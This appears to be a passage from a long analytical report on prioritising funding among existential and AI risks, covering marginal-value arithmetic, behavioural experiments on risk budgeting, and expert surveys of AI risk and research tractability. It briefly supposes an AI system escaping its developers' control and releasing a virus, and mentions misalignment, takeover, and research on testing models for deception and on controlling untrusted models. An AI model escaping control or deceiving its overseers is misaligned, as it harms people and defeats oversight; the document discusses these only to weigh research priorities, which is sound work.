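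People disagree about whether AI risks are low enough for Grilo's shortcut, but an estimate of total risk is enough to cap the advantage one risk can have over another. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites Ord's estimate of 16.6% for this century and a median of 19% from attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. If the total is one in six, the probability of surviving any single risk is between five in six and 1, so the advantage is at most 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2. A total of 19% raises that limit to about 1.23.

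A pessimist who thinks an AI takeover has a 50% chance and a catastrophic misuse of AI has a 5% chance should value a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk 1.9 times as much as the same cut in misuse risk. If they put takeover at 90%, the ratio is 9.5. Two funders who agree about what each grant would achieve could therefore choose different grants because they disagree about how likely a takeover is. Usually, though, the larger risk's advantage is smaller than the other differences between causes. Two risks could easily differ tenfold in tractability or in the number of people already working on them, while a factor of 1.2 settles the choice only between grants that are nearly equal.

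High risks elsewhere have a much larger effect on the value of any of this work. Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate of the cost of preventing extinction from biological catastrophes, in which spending $250 billion reduces the risk by one hundredth of its size. By one of the estimate's three methods, the programme would cost $18 to $50 for each year of human life it saved, if humanity would otherwise last a million years. If all existential risks together come to 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because humanity would probably escape one catastrophe only to meet another soon after. If they come to 1%, the cost hardly changes.

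Thorstad's correction can determine whether a funder should prefer preventing extinction to buying bed nets, but it does not help the funder choose between two extinction risks. Thorstad assumes for simplicity that no two kinds of catastrophe happen in the same century, so total risk is the sum of the individual risks, and reducing any of them by one percentage point is worth the same.

### Catastrophes that come together

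That simplification changes how much a one-point cut in a risk adds to overall survival, as would any other departure from independence. For the 20% and 5% risks, a point off either adds a full point to overall survival if the two catastrophes never happen in the same world, so the larger risk has no advantage. If they are independent, both happen in 1% of worlds, and a point off the larger risk adds 1.19 times as much to survival as a point off the smaller.

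Catastrophes with a common cause would coincide more often than independent ones. Rushed AI development, for example, might make both a takeover and a misuse catastrophe more likely. Suppose both happen in 2.5% of worlds, so half of misuse catastrophes come with a takeover. If grants prevent typical catastrophes of each kind, a point off misuse adds only half a point to overall survival, while a point off takeover adds 0.875. The advantage of reducing takeover risk rises to a factor of 1.75, and the grant that cuts the smaller risk by 4 points now adds less to survival than the one that cuts the larger by 3.

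The model also assigns each dollar to a single risk, so it leaves out spending that reduces several risks at once. If the same budget could slow rushed development and add 2 percentage points to each survival probability, overall survival would be 82% × 97%, or 79.5%. That is higher than if the whole budget went to either risk alone, even though a 2-point gain would look like the worst option for each risk considered separately. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects more broadly to the habit of treating existential risks as nearly independent, because asking which risk is biggest only makes sense if they are. The example partly supports this objection, because a funder who began by ranking the risks might never consider a grant that helps with both.

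Economists have a similar problem with ordinary hazards. Courbage (2017) notes that the standard model of prevention assumes a decision-maker faces only one risk, such as fire or burglary, and asks how spending on one risk should change when several depend on each other. If one catastrophe would prevent another, reducing the risk of the first may increase the risk of the second.

### Outcomes that are not equally bad

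Multiplying survival probabilities treats every catastrophe as the same total loss. Misalignment, misuse and power concentration do not obviously fit that assumption. People can recover from a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a month, and the losses from several such attacks can be added together. A small group with unchecked power might rule for ten years or forever, and most people could still be alive either way.

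The model can also cover partial losses. Suppose the 5% risk is a permanent dictatorship that would destroy half the value of the future, and the 20% risk is extinction. A catastrophe that is half as bad counts like one that is half as likely, so reducing the smaller risk by 4 points is worth only 2. Spending everything on the larger risk preserves 83% × 97.5%, or 80.9%, of the future's value on average. Spending everything on the smaller one preserves 80% × 99.5%, or 79.6%. The smaller risk was the better choice when both catastrophes were total losses, but it would remain so only if the dictatorship were at least about 90% as bad as extinction.

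Few people could defend a judgement that precise. Pablo (2022), on the EA Forum, follows Ord in thinking that a permanent collapse of civilisation might be somewhat better or somewhat worse than extinction, and that both are incalculably worse than humanity reaching its full potential. On that view, permanent collapse and extinction can be treated as equally bad, at least when the comparison is not close. Pablo also repeats Ord's warning about technologies that raise both the risk and the potential of the future. AI is the main example. A funder who counted only survival probabilities would overvalue work that prevents a catastrophe by giving up the technology's benefits.

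### Money that does not buy points at a constant rate

Elga and colleagues assume that each extra dollar adds the same number of points, though they say this is unrealistic in most situations. They told the participants in their experiments, who often departed from the best division, to assume it too. They also assume that the budget cannot eliminate any risk completely. Like the shortcut S × t ÷ N, a constant rate suits only small grants, and it explains why the best division in their model so often gives everything to one risk.

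The product rule also works with logarithmic returns. Minimising the sum of risks A and B put 867 of the 1,040 people on A, the larger risk. Maximising the chance of surviving both puts about 879 on A and 161 on B. Ten newcomers should still choose B, where they would do about 4.1 times as much good as on A, compared with 4.5 times when minimising the sum.

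## Experiments on how people divide money among risks

When the best way to divide a budget is known, researchers can measure how far people stray from it. Psychologists and economists have done this with hypothetical budgets of millions and with real stakes of pennies. People put too little money on the worst risk in some experiments and too much in others, so the marginal rule is useful for more than correcting a focus on the largest risk.

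### Splitting $100 million three ways

In November 2023 Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 783 who finished and passed an attention check. Each participant played the head of an organisation that reduces existential risk and divided a hypothetical $100 million among projects against three independent disasters. They saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the full $100 million on it would lower that probability. Their aim was to minimise the chance that at least one disaster would happen. Each participant did six problems from a set of 120 and explained each answer in writing.

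The participants spread the money too evenly. Entropy, a measure of evenness, is 0 when one disaster gets everything, 0.69 for an equal split between two and 1.10 for an equal split among three. The best answers averaged 0.83, and the participants' answers averaged 1.03. Elga and colleagues compare this to savers who divide their pension contributions evenly across the available funds. Some of the evenness may come from averaging, because they describe a bias in mean allocations. If half the participants gave everything to one disaster and half gave everything to another, the mean would be an even split that nobody chose.

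Participants did give more to the disasters that money would reduce most, as they should. They were much less responsive to low survival probabilities. Elga and colleagues described this with a simple rule, or heuristic, that gives each disaster a score:

score = 2.39 × (its share of the total addressability) − 0.97 × (its share of the total survival probability)

The "share" is the disaster's figure divided by the sum of the figures for all three, and addressability is again the gain in survival that the whole budget would buy. The rule then divides the money in proportion to e raised to each score. If both weights were zero, the money would be split evenly, and larger weights concentrate it more. When Elga and colleagues fitted the same rule to the best answers, the weights were 2.98 for addressability and 3.63 for survival probability. Participants therefore gave addressability about 80%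 of the weight it has in the best answers, and survival probability only about 27%.

Here is what the rule does with three invented disasters that are equally addressable.

| | Disaster 1 | Disaster 2 | Disaster 3 | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival before spending | 30% | 60% | 80% | 14.4% |
| Points the whole budget would add | 15 | 15 | 15 | |
| Even split | $33m | $33m | $33m | 19.3% |
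| Participants' fitted rule | $39m | $32m | $29m | 19.6% |
| Best split | $100m | $0 | $0 | 21.6% |

The participants' rule leans towards the worst disaster, but so slightly that it does little better than an even split. (Elga and colleagues also checked whether people had misread the task and were maximising the sum of the survival probabilities instead of the product. Someone doing that would put everything on the most addressable disaster, and the answers did not look like that.)

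This error would matter less to a funder who thinks the real risks are modest. The experimenters drew disaster probabilities from between 1% and 99%, and survival probability matters a great deal when it is 30%. For the foundation officer's 20% and 5% risks, ignoring it would misjudge the relative value of reducing each risk by a percentage point by a factor of only 1.19. Spreading the money too evenly could be a bigger mistake. If returns are constant, every dollar spent on a less addressable risk reduces risk by less than it could have. If returns diminish, which is more realistic, some spreading is correct. Participants were told to assume constant returns, but they may have spread the money out of a habit that works well elsewhere.

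### The same problems in other words

Perhaps people struggled because they had to work out the ratio of survival probability to addressability themselves. In January 2024 Elga and colleagues reworded the same 120 problems and gave them to new participants. One group (797 people after exclusions) saw the chance of avoiding each disaster with nothing spent and with the whole budget spent on it. The other group (492 people) also saw the factor by which spending the whole budget on a disaster would multiply that chance. For the disasters in the table, the factors would be 1.5, 1.25 and about 1.19. Participants who didn't understand the mathematics could have done well by favoring the disaster with the biggest factor.

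They did not do better. Their splits correlated with those from the original experiment at 0.83 for the first wording and 0.90 for the second. The correlation with the best splits was 0.52 for both wordings, down from 0.74 in the original experiment. The fitted weight on survival probability fell from 0.97 to 0.34 for the first wording and 0.40 for the second. The multiplying factors also seem to have confused people, since 59% of the group that saw them failed the attention question, compared with about a third of the others.

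Elga and colleagues conclude that wording made little difference. One test they cite found a difference of exactly zero between average allocations under the different wordings, but it could not have found any other result, because the three shares of a budget always add up to 100% and so always average a third. A regression that allows for this also found no significant effect. The lower correlations with the best splits suggest that the new wordings, if they had any effect, made the answers slightly worse.

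Elga and colleagues propose showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total existential risk. People would then not have to compare individual projects, but the team has not yet tested this in its experiments.

### Paying to stay in the game

People also spend too little on the larger risk when they face one risk at a time and their own money is at stake. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment in which participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out their accumulated bonus and ended the game. They could spend their earnings to lower the risk, and each £0.02 they spent halved it for that round.

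With these prices, a good player spends more against a larger risk. The first payment against a 10% risk removes 5 percentage points, the second removes 2.5 and the third 1.25. The first payment against a 2.5% risk also removes 1.25 points. So a player who should pay once against the 2.5% risk should pay three times against the 10% risk, which leaves a 1.25% risk in both cases. How much to pay depends on the money at stake, which is the bonus so far plus what the player can still expect to earn. The first payment is worth making once that total passes 40p for a 10% risk and £1.60 for a 2.5% risk.

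The experimenters found the best strategy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last round. Compared with that strategy, participants spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and they went extinct more often than necessary. People who spent about the same whatever the risk would make these errors, so the result looks like the even spreading in Elga's experiments.

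This is evidence against a general habit of overspending on large risks. But in the game, halving any risk had the same price, so reducing the larger risk was always the better value. The game therefore cannot show whether people would spend money on a large risk that money barely reduces, which is the mistake the marginal rule is supposed to prevent.

### Fixing the weakest link

People favor the worst risk when they have to choose which one to improve. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) studied prizes that people win only if two independent events both happen. If one event has a 20% chance and the other 40%, the chance of winning is 8%. Raising the 20% by 15 points or the 40% by 30 points would bring it to 14%, so a rational player should not care which. Lewis and colleagues expected people to be drawn to the larger number of points, but most participants preferred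 to improve the less likely event.

In the first of nine experiments (3,653 participants in total), 252 people could improve their odds of a small cash bonus by typing "ab" repeatedly. They agreed to type 59% of the time when it would improve the odds of the less likely event, and 49% of the time when it would improve the odds of the likelier event by an equivalent amount. In the second experiment, the experimenters made the likelier event the better deal by adding one to four points to its improvement, but people still chose to work for it 5 to 9 percentage points less often than for the less likely event. The third experiment displayed the overall chance of winning before and after each improvement. This shrank the preference for the less likely event to about 5 points, which suggests that labelling each option with its effect on the total risk would not fully correct people's errors.

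The way the choice was presented mattered more. In one experiment, 840 people each chose once between raising the chance of a less likely event and raising the chance of a likelier one. Of those asked which event to improve, 64% picked the less likely one. Others chose between two lotteries that included the improved odds, which is mathematically the same choice, and they split 50–50. Lewis and colleagues think that comparing the obstacles to success makes the worst one stand out. An officer who begins by ranking AI risks from largest to smallest is making the same kind of comparison.

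The most relevant participants were 67 managers, who imagined that their company would earn a $100 million bonus if two teams, one making the sensors for a self-driving car and the other its navigation software, both finished on time. They could help only one team, and helping either would raise the chance of the bonus by the same amount. Most (87%) chose the team that was less likely to finish. This is the strongest result in the series, but the sample is small and excludes 43 of the original 110 managers for inattention, rushing or misjudging which team was further behind.

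Participants in both sets of experiments leaned towards the worse risk, so this result conflicts less with that of Elga and colleagues than it first seems to. Lewis and colleagues usually made the options equally good, so any lean was an error. In most of the problems used by Elga and colleagues, the best split gives more than half the money to a single disaster, so a slight lean was much too small. A preference for balance could also partly explain both results, because people may want to make unequal chances more equal in one task and divide money evenly in the other. Lewis and colleagues accept that something like this may contribute to their findings.

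The participants whom Lewis and colleagues excluded for carelessness often leaned slightly toward the larger reduction in percentage points, while those who thought harder about the problem put the worst risk first.

### Ranking hazards for government money

The experiments so far told people exactly what their money would buy and measured whether they overvalued reductions in a larger risk. In *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life*, Horowitz and Carson (1993) instead let people rely on their own beliefs. They asked members of two parent-teacher associations to suppose that the government would spend $50 million a year on one of eight hazards, such as radon, car exhaust or pesticide residues on food, and to rank the hazards by where the money should go. The members also ranked them by current deaths, likely deaths in 20 years and danger to themselves.

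The parents also ranked the hazards by how many deaths the government could prevent with the same effort and expense, which is a measure of marginal risk reduction. A parent who followed the marginal rule and cared only about deaths would choose by this ranking alone. The parents did prefer hazards where they thought the government would be effective, but between two hazards where they expected the same effectiveness, they preferred the one they thought was deadlier. In the second survey, moving up one place in the ranking of future deaths affected their choice about twice as much as moving up one place in the ranking of preventable deaths.

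This comes closest to showing that the size of a risk matters to people in addition to how much can be done about it. But only 172 people gave complete answers, and they probably had vague ideas about what the government could prevent, so they might reasonably have used the number of deaths as a clue. Horowitz and Carson do not regard the preference as a mistake. The usual economic model predicts that people will pay more for the same reduction when they already face a high risk, partly because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. That reason does not apply to a foundation spending money on other people's behalf.

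### Removing a small risk completely

Some people would rather eliminate one risk than make a larger total reduction across several, a tendency called zero-risk bias. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, tested it in a postal survey of legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and experts on waste policy, 433 of whom replied. The question concerned two leaking landfills. One would cause eight cancer cases a year in a city of two million people, and the other would cause four a year in a city of one million. Respondents ranked three ways of using limited cleanup money:

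| | Cases left in the larger city | Cases left in the smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up both partially | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's landfill completely | 6 (or 7) | 0 | 6 (or 5) |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Half the respondents saw the version in which all three plans prevented six cases, and 18% of them ranked the complete cleanup first. The other half saw the version in which the complete cleanup prevented only five cases, so it should have ranked last. In that group, 42% did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it first.

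These figures are lower than chance would produce, though people often cite them as proof of a strong bias. Someone ranking the three plans at random would put the complete cleanup first a third of the time and avoid putting it last two-thirds of the time. Most respondents evidently did the arithmetic, and some of the 42% may have been careless. The differences between groups are more convincing evidence of a bias. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed it most often, while economists and waste experts showed it least. Return rates were low (9% for legislators), so none of the groups is representative.

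In Ritov, Baron and Hershey's *Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction*, people chose between a large cut in one risk and smaller cuts in two risks that added up to the same amount. Baron and colleagues cite this work as further evidence of zero-risk bias.

Zero-risk bias favors small risks, because a limited budget can eliminate only a small one. An applicant could credibly promise to close one narrow route to misuse for $10 million, but not to end misalignment. An officer with this bias might choose that grant over one that removed more risk but left most of the problem unsolved.

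The survey also asked respondents to imagine a solvent company that had dumped waste at a remote site where it could harm nobody, and a bankrupt company that had dumped the same waste at the edge of a growing town. Cleaning either site would cost the same, but 51% preferred to make the solvent company clean up its own harmless waste instead of the dangerous site. Baron and colleagues note that the law follows the same principle and may have good reasons for it. People who think AI companies should pay to fix the risks they create may be relying on a similar principle, which can direct money away from where it would reduce risk most.

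### Saving a larger share or more people

People care about the share of a problem that their money solves, even when no option would eliminate the problem. In Bartels (2006), *Proportion Dominance*, 44 students read about anthrax attacks and other emergencies. One program would save 225 of the 300 people at risk in one city, and another would save 230 of 920 in a second city. When students saw only one program, their average support on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.88 for the first program and 0.76 for the second. When they saw both, 48% of their answers still favored the first program, which saved a larger share but five fewer people.

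Five lives out of 230 is a small sacrifice, so this result does not show that people would give up fifty for a better percentage. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about analytical thinking were less likely to favor proportions. In later experiments, most participants agreed on reflection that saving more people was the right approach.

In another experiment Bartels describes, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked participants how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. Most participants (65%) set a higher bar for diseases that killed more people, so they would have funded a treatment for a rare disease while rejecting one for a common disease that would save more lives. But when the participants compared three treatments directly, with all the figures in front of them, 60% ranked them by lives saved and only 16% by the proportion saved.

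The way people picture those at risk can also change their answers. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking in Policy Preference*, showed 30 students figures representing the people or animals in danger. The figures moved onto the screen together or separately, and ended up in the same rows either way. On a scale where 1 meant a strong preference for saving the larger proportion, students who saw the figures move together averaged 0.56, and those who saw them move separately averaged 0.34.

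Bartels gives Milwaukee as a real example. After a parasite in the city's water made many people ill in 1993, the city spent $89 million on improvements, including treatment that removed about 99.999% of the parasite, up from about 99%. Bartels sees this as a costly attempt to get close to zero for a small absolute gain. The example is weaker than it looks, because people fall ill from the parasites that get through, and that share fell from about 1% to 0.001%, a thousandfold reduction. The spending should be judged by comparing the illnesses it prevented with those that $89 million could have prevented elsewhere, which Bartels does not estimate.

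Someone who judged the officer's first pair of grants by shares would choose correctly but be far too confident, and would choose wrongly if the smaller risk were tiny.

### Whether funders make the same mistakes

None of these experiments tested professional grantmakers as a group. The nearest equivalents are the managers who put the worst first and the legislators, judges and executives who answered the landfill questions. Elga and colleagues say that researchers should repeat their study with policymakers before drawing strong conclusions for society. They also cite Berman and colleagues (2018) on charitable giving, where people often do not treat explicit information about effectiveness as decisive. A donor who ignores that information may be choosing a favorite problem rather than the largest one.

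Most of the experiments also told participants the probabilities and the exact effect of the money. Participants in Elga's first experiment handled addressability fairly well under those conditions. A foundation officer has to estimate addressability, and may rely on size instead because it is easier to find out, as the parents ranking hazards may have done. An experiment that hid addressability, or made people pay to learn it, would be closer to the officer's situation.

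The evidence is too mixed to call choosing the largest risk the common mistake. People who rank risks by size and then ask which one to fix may plausibly make it, but people who divide a budget tend to give too little to the worst risk. The appeal of complete solutions and high percentages also favors small problems. Advice to resist the largest risk could therefore make decisions worse. If the participants had followed it in the example of the three disasters, they would have moved money away from Disaster 1, which should have received all of it.

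## Expert surveys of AI risks with and without mitigation

The participants in those experiments mostly knew what their money would achieve. Nobody knows that for AI risks, so the foundation officer has to rely on the judgement of people who study them. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, both with and without extra efforts to prevent it. The officer could rank the risks by size using the estimates without extra effort, and compare the two sets to see where effort seems to reduce risk most.

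### How the panel worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then answer again. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025. The repetition is meant to resolve disagreements caused by misread definitions, so that only real disagreements remain.

To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each estimate comes from far fewer than 272 people. For example, 125 experts claimed expertise in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in power centralization, 68 in competitive dynamics and 34 in environmental harm.

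Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Someone who saw a 20% chance of catastrophe would put 20 points on the top level. The reported chance of catastrophe is the average number of points the experts put on that level.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The survey gave no further detail about those efforts. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific budget, such as a percentage of GDP, would steer the answers without meaning much to the experts. They accept that different experts may have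 imagined different policies.

### What counted as a catastrophe

A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level on any of ten scales. The top levels included more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, a total surveillance state, and the collapse of democracy worldwide. According to MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology group that led the study, experts had to use the highest level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

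An expert who expected a cyberattack to cost $100 billion and one who expected it to kill two million people would therefore have put their points in the same severity level. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, far less than regulators in rich countries do. Saeri and colleagues concede that harms in the same level may not be equally severe, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

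The survey's probability estimates are therefore enough to compare risks only if the risks' typical catastrophes are about equally bad. An officer who thinks the worst outcomes of power centralization are much worse than a $100 billion loss should give more weight to each percentage point of that risk.

### The same risks in three orders

The table shows seven of the 24 risks, ordered from the most to the least likely to cause a catastrophe under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking, whether a person or the AI system itself uses them to cause harm. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems as a result.

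| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Percentage points removed (rank) | Share of the risk removed (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 (joint 1st) | 44% (4th) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 (3rd) | 43% (5th) |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 (5th) | 39% (6th) |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 (4th) | 47% (2nd) |
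| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 (7th) | 29% (7th) |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 (joint 1st) | 58% (1st) |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 (6th) | 45% (3rd) |

(The trade news site PPC Land gives the figures for environmental harm and the mitigated figure for false information. Saeri and colleagues rounded the mitigated figures to whole percentages, so the shares could be off by a few points.)

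Competitive dynamics changes rank the most with mitigation. Without mitigation, it is a smaller risk than power centralization (16.6% versus 18.0%), but the experts expected mitigation to reduce it by ten percentage points, compared with only seven for power centralization. Environmental harm moves the other way in the ranking. Without mitigation, it is about as large a risk as misalignment, but mitigation reduces it so little in their estimates that it ends up level with dangerous capabilities and weapons as one of the largest remaining risks.

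The officer's three applications concern misalignment, misuse and the concentration of power. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most serious part of misuse, ranks first by size and by the number of points mitigation removes. Misalignment ranks below power centralization by size, above it by points removed, and first by the share of the risk removed.

These changes are small, though, and the estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for competitive dynamics from 12.0% to 21.6%. These intervals overlap too much to establish even which risk is larger. The reductions may be more reliable than the levels, because the same experts rated each risk in both scenarios. Statistical tests confirmed that the ratings fell for all 24 risks, but not that one fell further than another. Given rounding, misalignment and power centralization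 could both have fallen by about 7.5 points. The gap between competitive dynamics and power centralization is too large for rounding to explain.

The ranking of risks by size also depends on how researchers ask the question. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and power centralization second with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics did not make the top five, although it tied for the highest average severity. Overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity.

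The experts' ranking of the risks is probably more trustworthy than their absolute estimates. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do, and earlier research found that specialists give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though for catastrophes that kill 800 million people. If the experts exaggerated every risk tenfold, the ranking would stay the same, but each grant would remove only a tenth as much risk. Uneven exaggeration would be worse for the officer because it could change the ranking. The panel disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no track record to check estimates against, than about some risks that have one, such as cybercrime.

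### Tractability or room to fall

The larger risks fell more with mitigation, but Saeri and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference reflects tractability and how much arises because larger risks have further to fall. For example, a 20% chance of catastrophe can fall by ten percentage points, but an 8% chance cannot.

The published numbers allow a rough check on whether larger risks having more room to fall is enough to explain the pattern. Suppose the experts had no view about tractability and assumed that mitigation would remove the same share of every risk, about 44%, which is the average across the seven risks in the table.

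| Risk | Points removed if mitigation cut every risk by 44% | Points the experts actually removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 9.2 | 9 |
| Power centralization | 7.9 | 7 |
| Misalignment | 7.5 | 8 |
| Environmental harm | 7.5 | 5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| False information | 5.6 | 5.8 |

Five of the seven risks are within a point of the prediction, so room to fall could explain nearly all of their differences. The other two, environmental harm and competitive dynamics, are the only risks in the table where the experts seem to have had a distinct view of how much mitigation would help.

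Even the result for competitive dynamics may come from the wording of the scenario. Companies and governments that race each other have a reason not to take precautions, because precautions slow them down. The mitigated scenario told the experts to assume that companies and governments do make sensible efforts, which already removes a good part of the problem. The large reduction might therefore mean that racing would be less dangerous if people raced less, which is true but gives the officer nothing to fund. (The estimate for environmental harm has a simpler weakness, which is that it rests on 34 experts at most.)

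Tractability can differ at least tenfold between problems, but the experts' answers varied far less. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, the average severity they estimated was between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower with mitigation for each of the 24 risks. People who have to imagine an unspecified package of measures may tend to assume that it helps with everything to a similar degree. That seems more likely than all these risks, from discrimination to AI takeover, being about equally tractable. In comments on misalignment that the research team showed to the panel, several experts doubted that pragmatic measures would be enough, and one expected them to help only a little. The panel's average for misalignment still fell by nearly half.

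Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how tractable each risk is and that the study "leaves this tractability untouched". The project's websites make this limit less clear. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart, ranks the risks by how much mitigation lowers their average severity. The initiative's summary page for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents quotations from the experts as views on tractability. One expert calls power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies developing AI are often in the best position to profit from it. The officer should weigh this argument about tractability, but it does not show how much risk a given amount of work would remove.

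### Why the gap is not the value of a grant

The officer has $10 million, but the experts were estimating the effect of everything that companies and governments might reasonably do, without being told what it would cost. Their estimates fell by 9.6 points for competitive dynamics and 7 for power centralization, so if measures against competitive dynamics cost 40% more than measures against power centralization, the latter would give a larger reduction per dollar. International agreements to slow a race could easily cost several times as much as stronger competition law, or much less.

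The gap also does not show how many times the effort would have to double, and tractability cannot be measured without that number. The example below uses invented headcounts.

| | Power centralization | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| People working on it now | 50 | 50 |
| People working on it with mitigation | 200 | 800 |
| Doublings of effort | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the risk removed | 39% | 58% |
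| Share removed by each doubling | 19% | 14% |

On these numbers, the risk from competitive dynamics falls further only because more people end up working on it. An additional person would do more good working on power centralization, which starts with the same number of people but poses a larger risk, and each doubling of the people working on it removes a larger share of that risk.

A total also doesn't show the order in which the gains come. Suppose nine points of the ten-point reduction for dangerous capabilities come from one cheap measure that every company is about to adopt. The officer's money would then pay for only the last point. If the gains instead depend on a treaty that has no effect until the major powers sign it, the officer's $10 million might achieve nothing, or it might secure the last signature.

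Business as usual assumes that nobody adds any measure against AI risks for five years, but governments and companies had already begun to add some. Part of the reduction in every risk will therefore happen without the officer. If half the reduction in risk from weapons and cyberattacks would happen anyway but none of the reduction in risk from power centralization would, extra effort could remove 4.5 points from the first risk and 7 from the second, reversing their order by points removed.

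### Catastrophes counted more than once

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding the probabilities together, because the categories overlap. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus that killed two million people, the event could count as both a weapons catastrophe and a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe. If the system had escaped its developers' control and released the virus itself, the event could count under misalignment too.

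The overlap is greatest for competitive dynamics. A race between companies would kill people indirectly, by making it more likely that one of them releases a system that does. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it was "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". So the ten points by which mitigation lowers the risk from competitive dynamics probably include some of the same catastrophes as the eight points for misalignment, and an officer who added the two would count those catastrophes twice.

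The overlap could still be a reason to fund work on competition, because slowing a race might lower several risks at once. Estimating that benefit would require knowing how often each of the other catastrophes would result from a race, which the experts did not estimate.

The power centralization category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality as well as the seizure of unchecked power. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup, and the seven-point reduction may come mostly from measures, such as competition policy, that would do little to stop one.

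### Asking what $10 million would do

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about tractability directly and used the same calculation as the officer's. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. They ran the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

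The experts rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that investing about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to score how promising each area was.

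Tractability made a considerable difference to the results. Each row of this table compares two areas that the experts rated as equally important.

| Importance of both areas | Area with higher tractability | Area with lower tractability |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | Testing models for deception and scheming (4.25) | Controlling access to AI systems (2.75) |
| 4.57 | Security of systems with several AI agents (4.00) | Securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware (3.00) |
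| 4.50 | Testing models' hacking abilities (4.25) | Protecting models from theft (3.25) |
| 4.25 | Measuring cyber threats from advanced AI (4.25) | Getting models to reveal what they know (3.25) |

An area can also score higher than a more important one if it is more tractable. The experts rated access control 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, which multiply to a score of about 13. They rated methods for controlling models that their developers do not trust 4.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, for a score of 17. By this measure, the officer should fund the control methods over access control.

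A larger funder might rank the areas differently. Many of the areas with high importance and low tractability involve security engineering, such as protecting supply chains and isolating the computers that run models. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need programmes of two to five years that cost more than $10 million, so a government with $500 million could reasonably rank them higher than the officer does. Like the COVID-19 vaccine, this work seems to have a threshold.

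Because the experts considered *additional* money, they could take into account how much each area already received. Their ratings are therefore closer to the value of the next unit of effort than the Delphi estimates are. But they rated research progress, and the officer wants to know how much the risk would fall. An expert could strongly agree that $10 million would bring measurable progress and also believe it would get researchers only a hundredth of the way to a solution.

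The arithmetic is also limited because the scores can put areas in a rough order but cannot show how much better one is than the next. A rating of 4 means "agree" and a 2 means "disagree", so a 4 does not stand for twice as much progress as a 2. Respondents also cannot use a scale that ends at 5 to indicate that one area is a hundred times more tractable than another.

That order is based on ratings from very few experts. The top area, forecasting the new abilities that models gain as they grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. All three importance ratings were the maximum. If one had been a 3, the area would have dropped from first place to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few experts had rated them, and describe the results as directional.

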